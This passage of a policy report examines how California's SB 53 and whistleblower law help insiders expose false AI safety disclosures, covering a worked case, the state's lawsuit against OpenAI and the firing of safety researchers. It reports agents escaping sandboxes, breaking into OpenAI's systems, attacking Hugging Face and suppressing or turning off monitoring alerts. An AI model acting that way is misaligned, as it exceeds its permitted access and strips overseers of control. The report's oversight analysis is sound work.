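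The Midas Project based its GPT-5.3-Codex allegation on a comparison of public documents. That method fails when the company's documents are consistent but wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Independent audits are another check, but Brundage and colleagues think audits that can rule out serious deception by the company are not yet feasible.

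In the deterrence model, how much insiders add to deterrence depends on the type of defect. Suppose outsiders always catch a missing public document, catch a contradiction half the time and never catch a test on the wrong version. If detection always brings the maximum $1 million fine, the expected fines without insiders are $1 million, $500,000 and nothing. If insiders expose 20% of what outsiders miss, the expected fine for a missing document doesn't change, but it rises to $600,000 for a contradiction and $200,000 for a test on the wrong version. A company that could gain $150,000 from any one of these defects would therefore publish its documents on time and keep them consistent even without insiders, but it would test the right version only if insiders might expose it.

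Better outside scrutiny could change how companies conceal information without ending the concealment. A company with something to hide would choose the kind of disclosure defect that outsiders can't see, so a larger share of the remaining defects would be ones only insiders could expose.

### What the ban on false statements covers

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its framework. AGORA's copy of the Act doesn't specify an audience for these statements, so on its face the ban applies to confidential filings and answers to reporters as well as published reports. A literally true statement can also violate the ban if it is materially misleading.

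The exception covers only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who believed a claim but never checked it may have been unreasonable, and one who knew a claim was false did not act in good faith, even if the claim looked plausible. Legislators added this exception late, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The same round of changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

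Emails, meeting notes and staff recollections can show whether the person who approved a false statement knew it was false, which a public document seldom does.

The Act's good-faith exception covers only statements. A large developer can also be fined for failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The Act has no good-faith exception for these failures, so a company could avoid a fine for an honest misstatement and still be fined for the conduct it misdescribed.

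Developers may lawfully leave some documents incomplete by redacting them. They must describe what they removed and why, but only as far as the concerns justifying the redaction allow. If the explanation is vague, readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result, but staff who have read the full version can. The developer must keep the redacted text, so the state could later demand it. The redaction clause covers published documents and does not expressly permit redactions in confidential filings.

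Outsiders can't check the confidential filings. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The state may pass incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal authorities and other agencies, but the clause that permits this does not mention the quarterly summaries of internal risk. The annual anonymised report on incidents also omits them. According to the committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments.

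### A worked case

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework to test each model for hacking ability before staff use it widely, and to add safeguards if the model solves more than half of a fixed set of tasks. In April it tests a model that solves 30%. The company then trains the model for another month, mostly on long tasks without supervision, and in May gives the new version to its whole research staff. In its next quarterly summary, the company tells the Office of Emergency Services that it has completed every test its framework requires for the model its staff are using. An engineer who ran the tests knows that they covered only the April version.

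Whether the summary is false depends partly on the company's framework, in which SB 53 requires it to describe how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new model report. If the company applies the same rule to its internal tests and treats a month of extra training as minor, the April tests might count for the May version and the sentence might be literally true. It could still mislead, because an official would assume that the company had tested the model its staff were using.

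The Act does not define "materially". In securities law, American courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably consider a fact important, and a Californian court might ask the same about a reasonable safety official. Suppose the engineer repeats the tests on the May version. If it solves 32% of the tasks, the company can argue that its omission changed nobody's view of the risk. If it solves 55%, the model has crossed the company's own limit and the omission is plainly important. At 48%, the score is still under the limit but has risen most of the way to it in a month, and a court could rule for either side.

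The company might be liable even at 32%. The ban covers statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and the summary sent to the state included a false claim that a safety check had taken place. An official deciding how far to trust the company would want to know that the check had not been done, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

The good-faith exception depends on who knew what. The compliance officer who signed the summary may have relied in good faith on an internal tracker that marked the tests as finished, but a court might find it unreasonable that she didn't check the version number. If the engineer had warned her before she signed, good faith would be hard to claim. If the warning had stopped at the engineer's manager, a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's, because the Act does not address this. The warning could therefore weaken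 the company's defence even if nobody acted on it, and repeating the claim three months later would weaken it further.

To be legally protected, the engineer must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation. She doesn't have to prove the violation, and LawAI considers this standard generally favourable to whistleblowers. The test log with its version number, the date when staff received the May version and the published text of the framework would probably be enough, but a feeling that the safety team was in a hurry would not. She also doesn't have to show that the model could kill 50 people, because she is reporting a broken rule, not a danger.

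The company's anonymous internal channel requires only a good-faith belief, a lower standard than reasonable cause. LawAI points out that a covered employee who honestly suspects a problem but lacks reasonable cause may use the channel, yet has no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her.

The Attorney General could then subpoena the test logs and compare them with the summary. The Act does not expressly tell the Office of Emergency Services to give him the summary, but he would presumably have a specific need to know its contents when investigating a false filing. He could sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If a court treated the false statement and the missed tests as two violations, the maximum would be $2 million. SB 53 provides only for fines in such a case, so he would need to use another law to seek an order to repeat the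 tests. LawAI doubts that the Attorney General has a clear mandate to act on a danger when nobody has broken the law, but a false summary is a violation he can pursue.

Without the engineer, the summary would probably stay in the state's files. An official reading it would have no logs to check it against, and nobody outside the government could read it.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

Before the mandates, a former OpenAI employee publicly described an alleged failure to get safety approval. In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, tested a new version of Bing on users in India. The two companies had a joint safety board to review such releases. In June 2024 the former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told The New York Times that some of his colleagues had believed the Indian version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not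 get the board's approval first, and that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely.

A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later acknowledged that the tests had included an early version of GPT-4.

Users in India could see that Bing was behaving oddly, but they could not tell which model was producing the answers or whether a board had approved it. Kokotajlo did not work at Microsoft and knew some of the story only second-hand, but he was right about the model, and Microsoft's first answer was wrong. The facts took about a year and a half to reach the public, and they came out through the press, where SB 53 does not protect disclosures.

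SB 53 would probably not have required either company to reveal the test. Outside estimates put the computing power used to train GPT-4 below the law's threshold. Even with a larger model, a company might argue that a trial on users was not a deployment, because the Act excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model. Today, a covered company could be in violation for skipping the board if its framework had promised such a review. The denial would be harder to punish, because a spokesman who repeats what colleagues told him may be acting in good faith. A court would then have to decide whether the company had made reasonable checks before answering.

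### Enforcement so far

No court seems to have decided a case under SB 53 in its first eleven months. According to Mission Local, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying, but also that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. The lack of visible reports is therefore weak evidence that companies are breaking the law.

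California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been more active under other laws. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, and sued on 16 November. His office also said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with Californian law more broadly.

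Much of California's case against OpenAI concerns misleading statements. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its internal policies and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's lawyers also cite OpenAI's report in early October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring.

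OpenAI told the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Attorney General Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the figure comes from the company and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the 80 may have been trivial.

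The state got that figure from the company, so no employee had to leak it. But the state's lawyers say OpenAI otherwise answered mainly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

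The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, the company weakened the check that would matter most when its own answers lacked detail. OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

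The lawsuit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for every person a statement misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost the company much more than the fines.

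California could challenge misleading safety claims even without SB 53's ban on them. The ban adds most when a company misleads only the state, as with a false quarterly summary, because no customers are deceived.

Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking a court order. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on press reports and the companies' own statements. It claims that companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which models acted without human intervention. The nonprofits can't seek SB 53's fines, which only the Attorney General can recover.

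From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual anonymised report on covered employees' disclosures that his office has reviewed. Its figures should give the first indication of whether safety staff are using the route that SB 53 created.

### Mistaken tips and unseen filings

Insiders may mistake disagreement for falsehood. A researcher who thinks a test was too easy may call a report misleading even though the company described the test accurately and judged it differently. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, two employees could have read the same framework in good faith and disagreed about whether it required a particular safeguard.

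Mistaken tips can outnumber true ones even when insiders rarely report a sound filing. Suppose that 5 of 100 filings are defective and that an insider reports each defective one with a probability of 20%. If insiders also wrongly report 2% of the 95 sound filings, the state can expect one true tip and about two false ones, so only about a third of the tips would be right.

How much time false tips waste depends on what they are about. If an employee reports that the company tested the wrong version of a model, the state can check by requesting one log, so a false tip wastes little time. Checking a report that the company's safeguards are inadequate takes experts and perhaps months, and the experts may still disagree. Insiders are therefore most useful as a check on facts such as dates, version numbers, missing results and skipped meetings. The legal standard of reasonable cause also favours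 such reports, because a log gives an employee better grounds than an opinion does.

A harder problem is that few insiders see the final filing. The engineer in the worked case knows which version the company tested, but she may never read the summary, and the compliance officer who knows its wording may not know about the tests. If nobody knows both, nobody can report a false statement, even though the staff together have all the evidence.

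An employee can report what the company did instead of reporting that its disclosure was false. For example, if the company's framework required tests on the current version of a model, an engineer can report that the company skipped them and leave the state to compare her report with the company's summary. This works less well when the conduct broke no rule and only the description of it was false.

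Every employee can read a published model report and compare it with her own work, so hundreds of people might notice a false sentence, instead of the two or three who might notice one in a confidential document. When legislators moved internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure to confidential summaries, they also reduced the number of employees who could notice false statements. SB 53 does not require a company to show the summary to the people whose tests it describes.

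## How disclosure rules change what an insider can safely report

In California, whether an engineer can report a false filing without losing her job depends largely on which duties the law places on her employer. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, the general whistleblower statute, forbids employers in every industry from retaliating against employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. When legislators give AI companies a new duty to disclose, they therefore also protect employees who report suspected violations of that duty, without having to amend section 1102.5.

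### From a duty to a protected report

If a developer misses SB 53's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, any employee with reasonable cause to believe so is protected if she tells a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. She can hardly explain why a report was due without describing the incident, so the protection covers that description too. LawAI draws the same conclusion about the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

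A new disclosure duty also affects whether employees can safely disclose trade secrets, which can expose them to lawsuits or even criminal charges. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a federal law has given immunity since 2016 to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The wording covers an engineer who hands over a confidential log to prove that her company skipped a legally required test, but not one who hands over the same log to prove that a model is dangerous when nobody has broken a rule.

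Covered employees may also report a danger from a catastrophic risk when the company has broken no rule. LawAI points out that the company itself has no duty to report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services. Unless the danger appears in a model report or a quarterly summary of internal risks, the state might learn of it only from these employees.

It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. A broad reading of "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of incidents could include anyone who works on information security, because stolen weights can amount to an incident. On a narrow reading, it might be only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to settle the question, and an employee has to decide whether to report before it does.

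LawAI suggests that reading news of a new AI whistleblower law might also make an employee more likely to come forward, even if section 1102.5 would have protected her anyway. Nobody has measured whether SB 53 had this effect.

### The internal channel

LawAI considers the quarterly reports to officers and directors the most important feature of SB 53's anonymous internal channel, because directors see both the concerns and the company's response. The reports could also make it harder for a company to claim that it made a false statement in good faith, if its directors had already read a warning that contradicted the statement.

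SB 53 requires the anonymous reporting channel to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the term. A company could put the channel under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive whom a report might accuse. The Act does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report, and LawAI thinks companies will often be able to. If only four people saw a test result, a report that describes it has four possible sources. An employee can protect herself by leaving out details, but then the company has less to investigate.

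The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline, but LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't require external reporting channels to be anonymous or confidential. Covered employees may also report a catastrophic danger to a "federal authority", but that term may not include members of Congress. They can't rely on SB 53's protection if they report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's incident reports, unless they are also reporting a violation of law.

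### The same definitions on both sides

Insiders are supposed to be a backstop for the disclosure duty. The main weakness of this design is that their extra protection depends on the same definitions as the duty, so it tends to end where the duty does. If an event falls short of a critical safety incident, the company may lawfully say nothing, so an employee who reports its silence is not reporting a violation. If the danger also falls short of a catastrophic risk, a covered employee has no protection for reporting the danger either.

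A covered employee can report some dangers months before the company would have to report anything, because most kinds of critical safety incident require harm that has already happened, while a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. But the risk must still meet the thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which LawAI calls high and difficult to calculate. It observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not be serious enough to report under the Act's wording.

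Protection also depends on the kind of harm. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes hypothetical tests showing that a model, with a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective help with terrorist attacks using conventional explosives. The example concerned an early draft of SB 53, but the final law's list of harms also omits conventional explosives. An employee who reported this result would probably have no protection unless the company had broken some other rule.

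### An employee who knew of a break-in

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had seen evidence of the agents' break-in to the company's own systems on 19 July 2026 and wanted to tell the state in early August, before OpenAI made it public. The table lists the grounds on which she might have claimed protection and compares the break-in with the attack on Hugging Face. No court has tested these readings of the law.

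| Ground for the report | Who may use it | Break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Attack on Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company failed to file an incident report | Any employee | Weak, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small | Weak, because a state official later said the attack was below the threshold |
| The models pose a danger from a catastrophic risk | Covered employees | Arguable, if she could foresee mass casualties or a $1 billion loss | Somewhat stronger, because the agents had shown that they could attack another firm |
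| The company broke its own safety framework | Any employee | Depends on what the framework promised | Depends on what the framework promised |
| The company made a false statement about catastrophic risk | Any employee | Depends on what it had said | Depends on what it had said |
| Someone broke another law | Any employee | Unlikely, because the systems were OpenAI's own | Plausible under laws against hacking |

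An employee who is wrong about the law can still be protected if her belief was reasonable. The engineer could argue that the agents had deceived the company in a way that made the event reportable, and she might keep her protection even if the state disagreed. That argument became harder to make after the official gave his opinion on 10 August, because an employee who knew that the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable would struggle to show that she reasonably thought a smaller event was.

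Section 1102.5 might protect an insider who reported the Hugging Face case as a hacking crime, because it covers reports of any crime, not just violations of SB 53. But hacking laws generally require a person to intend the unauthorised access, and no person told the agents to break in. Whether the insider had reasonable cause to suspect a crime would depend on what the staff knew and allowed.

An insider's best ground for a report may be her employer's own safety framework. If the company promised there to halt a test whenever an agent left its sandbox, she could report that the test went on, but if it promised only to respond appropriately, she would have to show that the response was inappropriate.

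A similar problem affects warnings given before an incident. In October 2026, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's treatment of employees. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. Citing The New York Times, the letter says the executives replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Poor monitoring is not in itself a violation of SB 53, so the two employees would have had to show that it broke a promise in the framework or created a danger on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

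The gap can be large even if insiders work well as a backstop for existing rules. Suppose 40 of every 100 hazards are reportable, companies report 80% of those, and insiders have a 20% chance of exposing a hidden hazard if the law protects them and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Companies then report 32 hazards. If the law protects only reports about reportable hazards, insiders expose 1.6 of the 8 that companies illegally conceal and 1.2 of the 60 that companies may lawfully keep to themselves. If the law protected reports about all 100, insiders would expose 13.6 hazards instead of 2.8. The numbers are invented, and the unreportable hazards would be less severe on average, but the example shows why widening protection can matter more than strengthening it where the duty to report already applies.

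### How the bill became narrower

According to LawAI, an early draft of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees at frontier developers if they reported a "critical risk", then defined as a risk to more than 100 people or of at least $1 billion in damage. The final Act lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50, which made more dangers reportable, but it limited this protection to covered employees and excluded contractors.

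Frontier AI companies often hire contractors to attack models in search of flaws and to run safety evaluations. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is really an employee. An outside evaluation firm can't make that argument, and SB 53 doesn't protect the firm if the developer retaliates, for instance by ending its access, after the firm reports a danger or helps a government investigation.

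The late concessions on transparency also weakened employees' position, although they left the whistleblower section unchanged. When legislators raised the revenue threshold for the stricter duties, employees at the newly excluded companies lost the chance to report a breach of the framework as a violation. After legislators dropped the independent audits, misleading an auditor no longer violated the Act. Cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million also reduced the effect of each report. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected fine in the deterrence model fell from $2 million to $200,000.

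### Laws that protect more than the duties cover

Other jurisdictions have made what an employee may report depend less on what a company must disclose. The federal entry in the table is a bill that has not become law.

| | Contractors | Dangers that break no law | Disclosure to the press | Remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | No | Only for covered employees, and only catastrophic risks | No | Lawsuit for damages and an injunction; state penalty of up to $10,000 |
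| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Yes | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | No | Reinstatement, back pay, penalty of up to $10,000, punitive damages in the worst cases |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Generally no | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Possibly, under one provision of Illinois law | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
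| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | No, but it includes conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules | Yes, under conditions | Compensation and penalties under national law |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes | Security lapses, and failure to respond to a specific danger | Not among the listed recipients | Reinstatement and double back pay |

New York's standard has no minimum number of casualties, and LawAI says it covers significant harm to even one person. An employee in New York who learned of the 19 July break-in could argue that agents with administrator access posed a substantial danger, without predicting a billion-dollar loss. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to the state, whereas California lets employees choose where to report first.

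Illinois's general whistleblower statute similarly protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger, and LawAI emphasises that it covers every industry. But most people who work on frontier models are in California, so the two broader state laws protect only a minority of them.

In the EU, protection still depends on a breach of legal duties, but those duties are wider. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The AI Office's online tool, which opened in November 2025, accepts anonymous reports. Signatories to the code of practice must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody was injured, so an employee could more plausibly claim that a company committed a violation by not reporting a break-in. It is less clear whether this duty applies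 to a prototype that the company never put on the European market.

The Directive is also the only one of the five that clearly protects some disclosures to the press. A person may go public after official channels have failed to act in time, or at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The Directive also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which LawAI considers significant in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. But it would probably do little to protect an engineer employed there against dismissal, because Californian law governs her contract.

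The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would protect employees across the United States. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and gives them six years to bring a claim. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* adds that they would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and their own employer as the places they could safely report to, which would settle the doubt SB 53 leaves about members of Congress.

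The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover several of the out-of-scope facts at OpenAI. It defines a security vulnerability as any lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means, whether or not a theft followed. William Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 would fit, as would the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's employee forum if the stolen design details count as AI technology. The attack on Hugging Face fits less well because the agents were taking another company's data. An employee reporting that attack could instead rely on the part of the bill that covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger.

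In late September 2026, Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, and Congress does not seem to have passed it by early December. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen the current proposals before it passes any of them.

Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require frontier developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent verification. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), one sponsor's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law, so employees in California could presumably still report a company that broke the new federal duties. But SB 53's protection for reports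 of catastrophic danger might not survive, depending on how Congress worded the bill.

Two arguments for narrower protection apply mainly to disclosures to the press or to competitors. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies acquire competitors' secrets by hiring their staff. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. These arguments give little reason to refuse protection to a contractor who reports a danger confidentially to an official.

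### What retaliation costs

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's threshold, takes in $10,000 in under eleven minutes. SB 53 left this fine unchanged but set a maximum penalty of $1 million for breaches of its own transparency duties.

The fine for dismissing an employee would not by itself deter a company that wanted to frighten its staff. Suppose that one dismissal halves the chance that other employees will expose a concealed incident, from 20% to 10%. The expected fine for each concealed incident then falls by $100,000, which is ten times the fine for the dismissal.

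The employee's own lawsuit is a stronger deterrent. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Some AI researchers hold equity worth millions of dollars, so the damages could be many times the state's fine. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating. These protections apply only if the law covered her disclosure.

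### How companies might respond

When a company tells staff that it has reported an incident, it spares the state duplicate reports from them. But if the company's report is thin, the notice could also make it legally riskier for an employee to give the state more detail, though no court has considered this. Once she knows that the company has reported the incident, she no longer has reasonable cause to believe that it failed to report. If she thinks the "short and plain statement" that California requires left out something important, she is protected only if the omission made the filing incomplete or misleading under the Act, or if she can point to another violation or a catastrophic danger. She may not have seen the filing, and so may not know whether it was incomplete or misleading.

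Companies may also write vaguer frameworks. Employees can safely report a company for breaking a precise promise, which gives the company a reason to replace "within 30 days" with "in a timely manner". Anthropic's separate, thinner compliance framework fits this explanation, but worry about fines or critics alone could also explain it. Whistleblower protection strengthens the incentive by making broken promises more likely to come to light. How much is conjecture, because nobody has compared frameworks from before and after SB 53 to find out. SB 53 limits the vagueness somewhat by listing subjects that frameworks must cover.

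### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

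The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Over the summer, Balesni argued inside the company against new model designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to read. He said he discussed a proposal on the subject with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the attack, and Korbak said he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

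On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their Signal messages. Security staff examined the three researchers' personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

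The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had opened it by mistake, using access from an earlier task that she had asked the company to remove, and had reported it immediately. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

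OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told KJZZ that the researchers had violated policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which leaves its reason for dismissing her unclear.

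OpenAI has not published its findings, and the disappearing messages may make it hard for either side to prove what the researchers wrote. Neither account describes a report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people covered employees may safely report to, so conversations with METR or Greenblatt would not be protected even if they concerned a catastrophic danger. Balesni's discussions with the executive could be protected if he reasonably believed that the new designs created such a danger, or that pursuing them would break the law. If he sued on that basis and showed that the discussions contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

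Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Unlike the dispute over model designs, her concerns about child safety had no obvious connection to catastrophic risk, so SB 53's special protection would probably not have applied.

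The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside auditors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with both recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors.

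In their letter of 29 October, House Democrats called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked the company to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. By then OpenAI had run a pilot in which staff from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. In the lawsuit it filed on 16 November, California accused OpenAI more generally of discouraging employees from speaking up.

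Whichever account is true, the dismissals could affect whether other employees speak up, because that decision depends on what they think will happen to them. In the earlier example, a company that gains $150,000 by hiding an incident reports it only if the chance of an insider exposing it is above 15%. If the dismissals reduced that chance from 20% to 14%, the company would start hiding incidents again. The evidence of such a change is anecdotal. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns, but nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff.

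Korbak wants AI companies to write clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors. Anthropic adopted one such rule in October, when it gave METR staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them. The rule makes an exception for model architectures, which the OpenAI researchers had raised concerns about.

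## Evidence from industries with older reporting duties

Nobody has measured whether fear of whistleblowers makes AI companies disclose more honestly, but researchers have studied the same question in American finance since the 2000s. Public companies there have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, so an employee who reveals false accounts exposes a defective disclosure. Health care is a useful comparison because a federal law pays people who reveal fraud against government programmes such as Medicare.

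Studies of these industries can show what whistleblowers add when disclosure is compulsory. They are much less able to show what whistleblowers would add without compulsory disclosure, which the four-world test also requires.

### Who exposes false accounts

The best-known study of complex economic crime does not support the US Senate Judiciary Committee's 2008 statement that insiders who speak up are "the only effective way to learn that wrongdoing has occurred" in such cases. The accounting scholar Heemin Lee quotes the statement in a doctoral dissertation on whistleblower laws.

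Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept American companies with at least $750 million in assets and, among other filters, dropped suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 cases. The companies almost never admitted wrongdoing when they settled, so these are alleged frauds.

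For each case, the three economists read about 800 news articles to find out who had brought the scandal to light. That person was often not the one the media called the whistleblower. They credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with exposing the energy company Enron, while the press credited Sherron Watkins, a vice president. Watkins had taken her doubts about the accounts to Enron's chief executive. Her warning, like the security warnings that Reuters described at OpenAI, went to the top of the company and did not by itself reach the public.

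Managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, usually after a change of management or during a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14% | 14% |
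| Financial analysts | 14% | 16% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13% | 9% |
| Journalists and other media | 13% | 23% |
| Auditors | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% | 6% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 11% | 8% |

Employees exposed more of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied than any other group did, but only one in six. Their true share is probably higher, because the researchers could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off the journalist or regulator who got the credit. The count of who revealed the AI incidents of 2026 has the same weakness.

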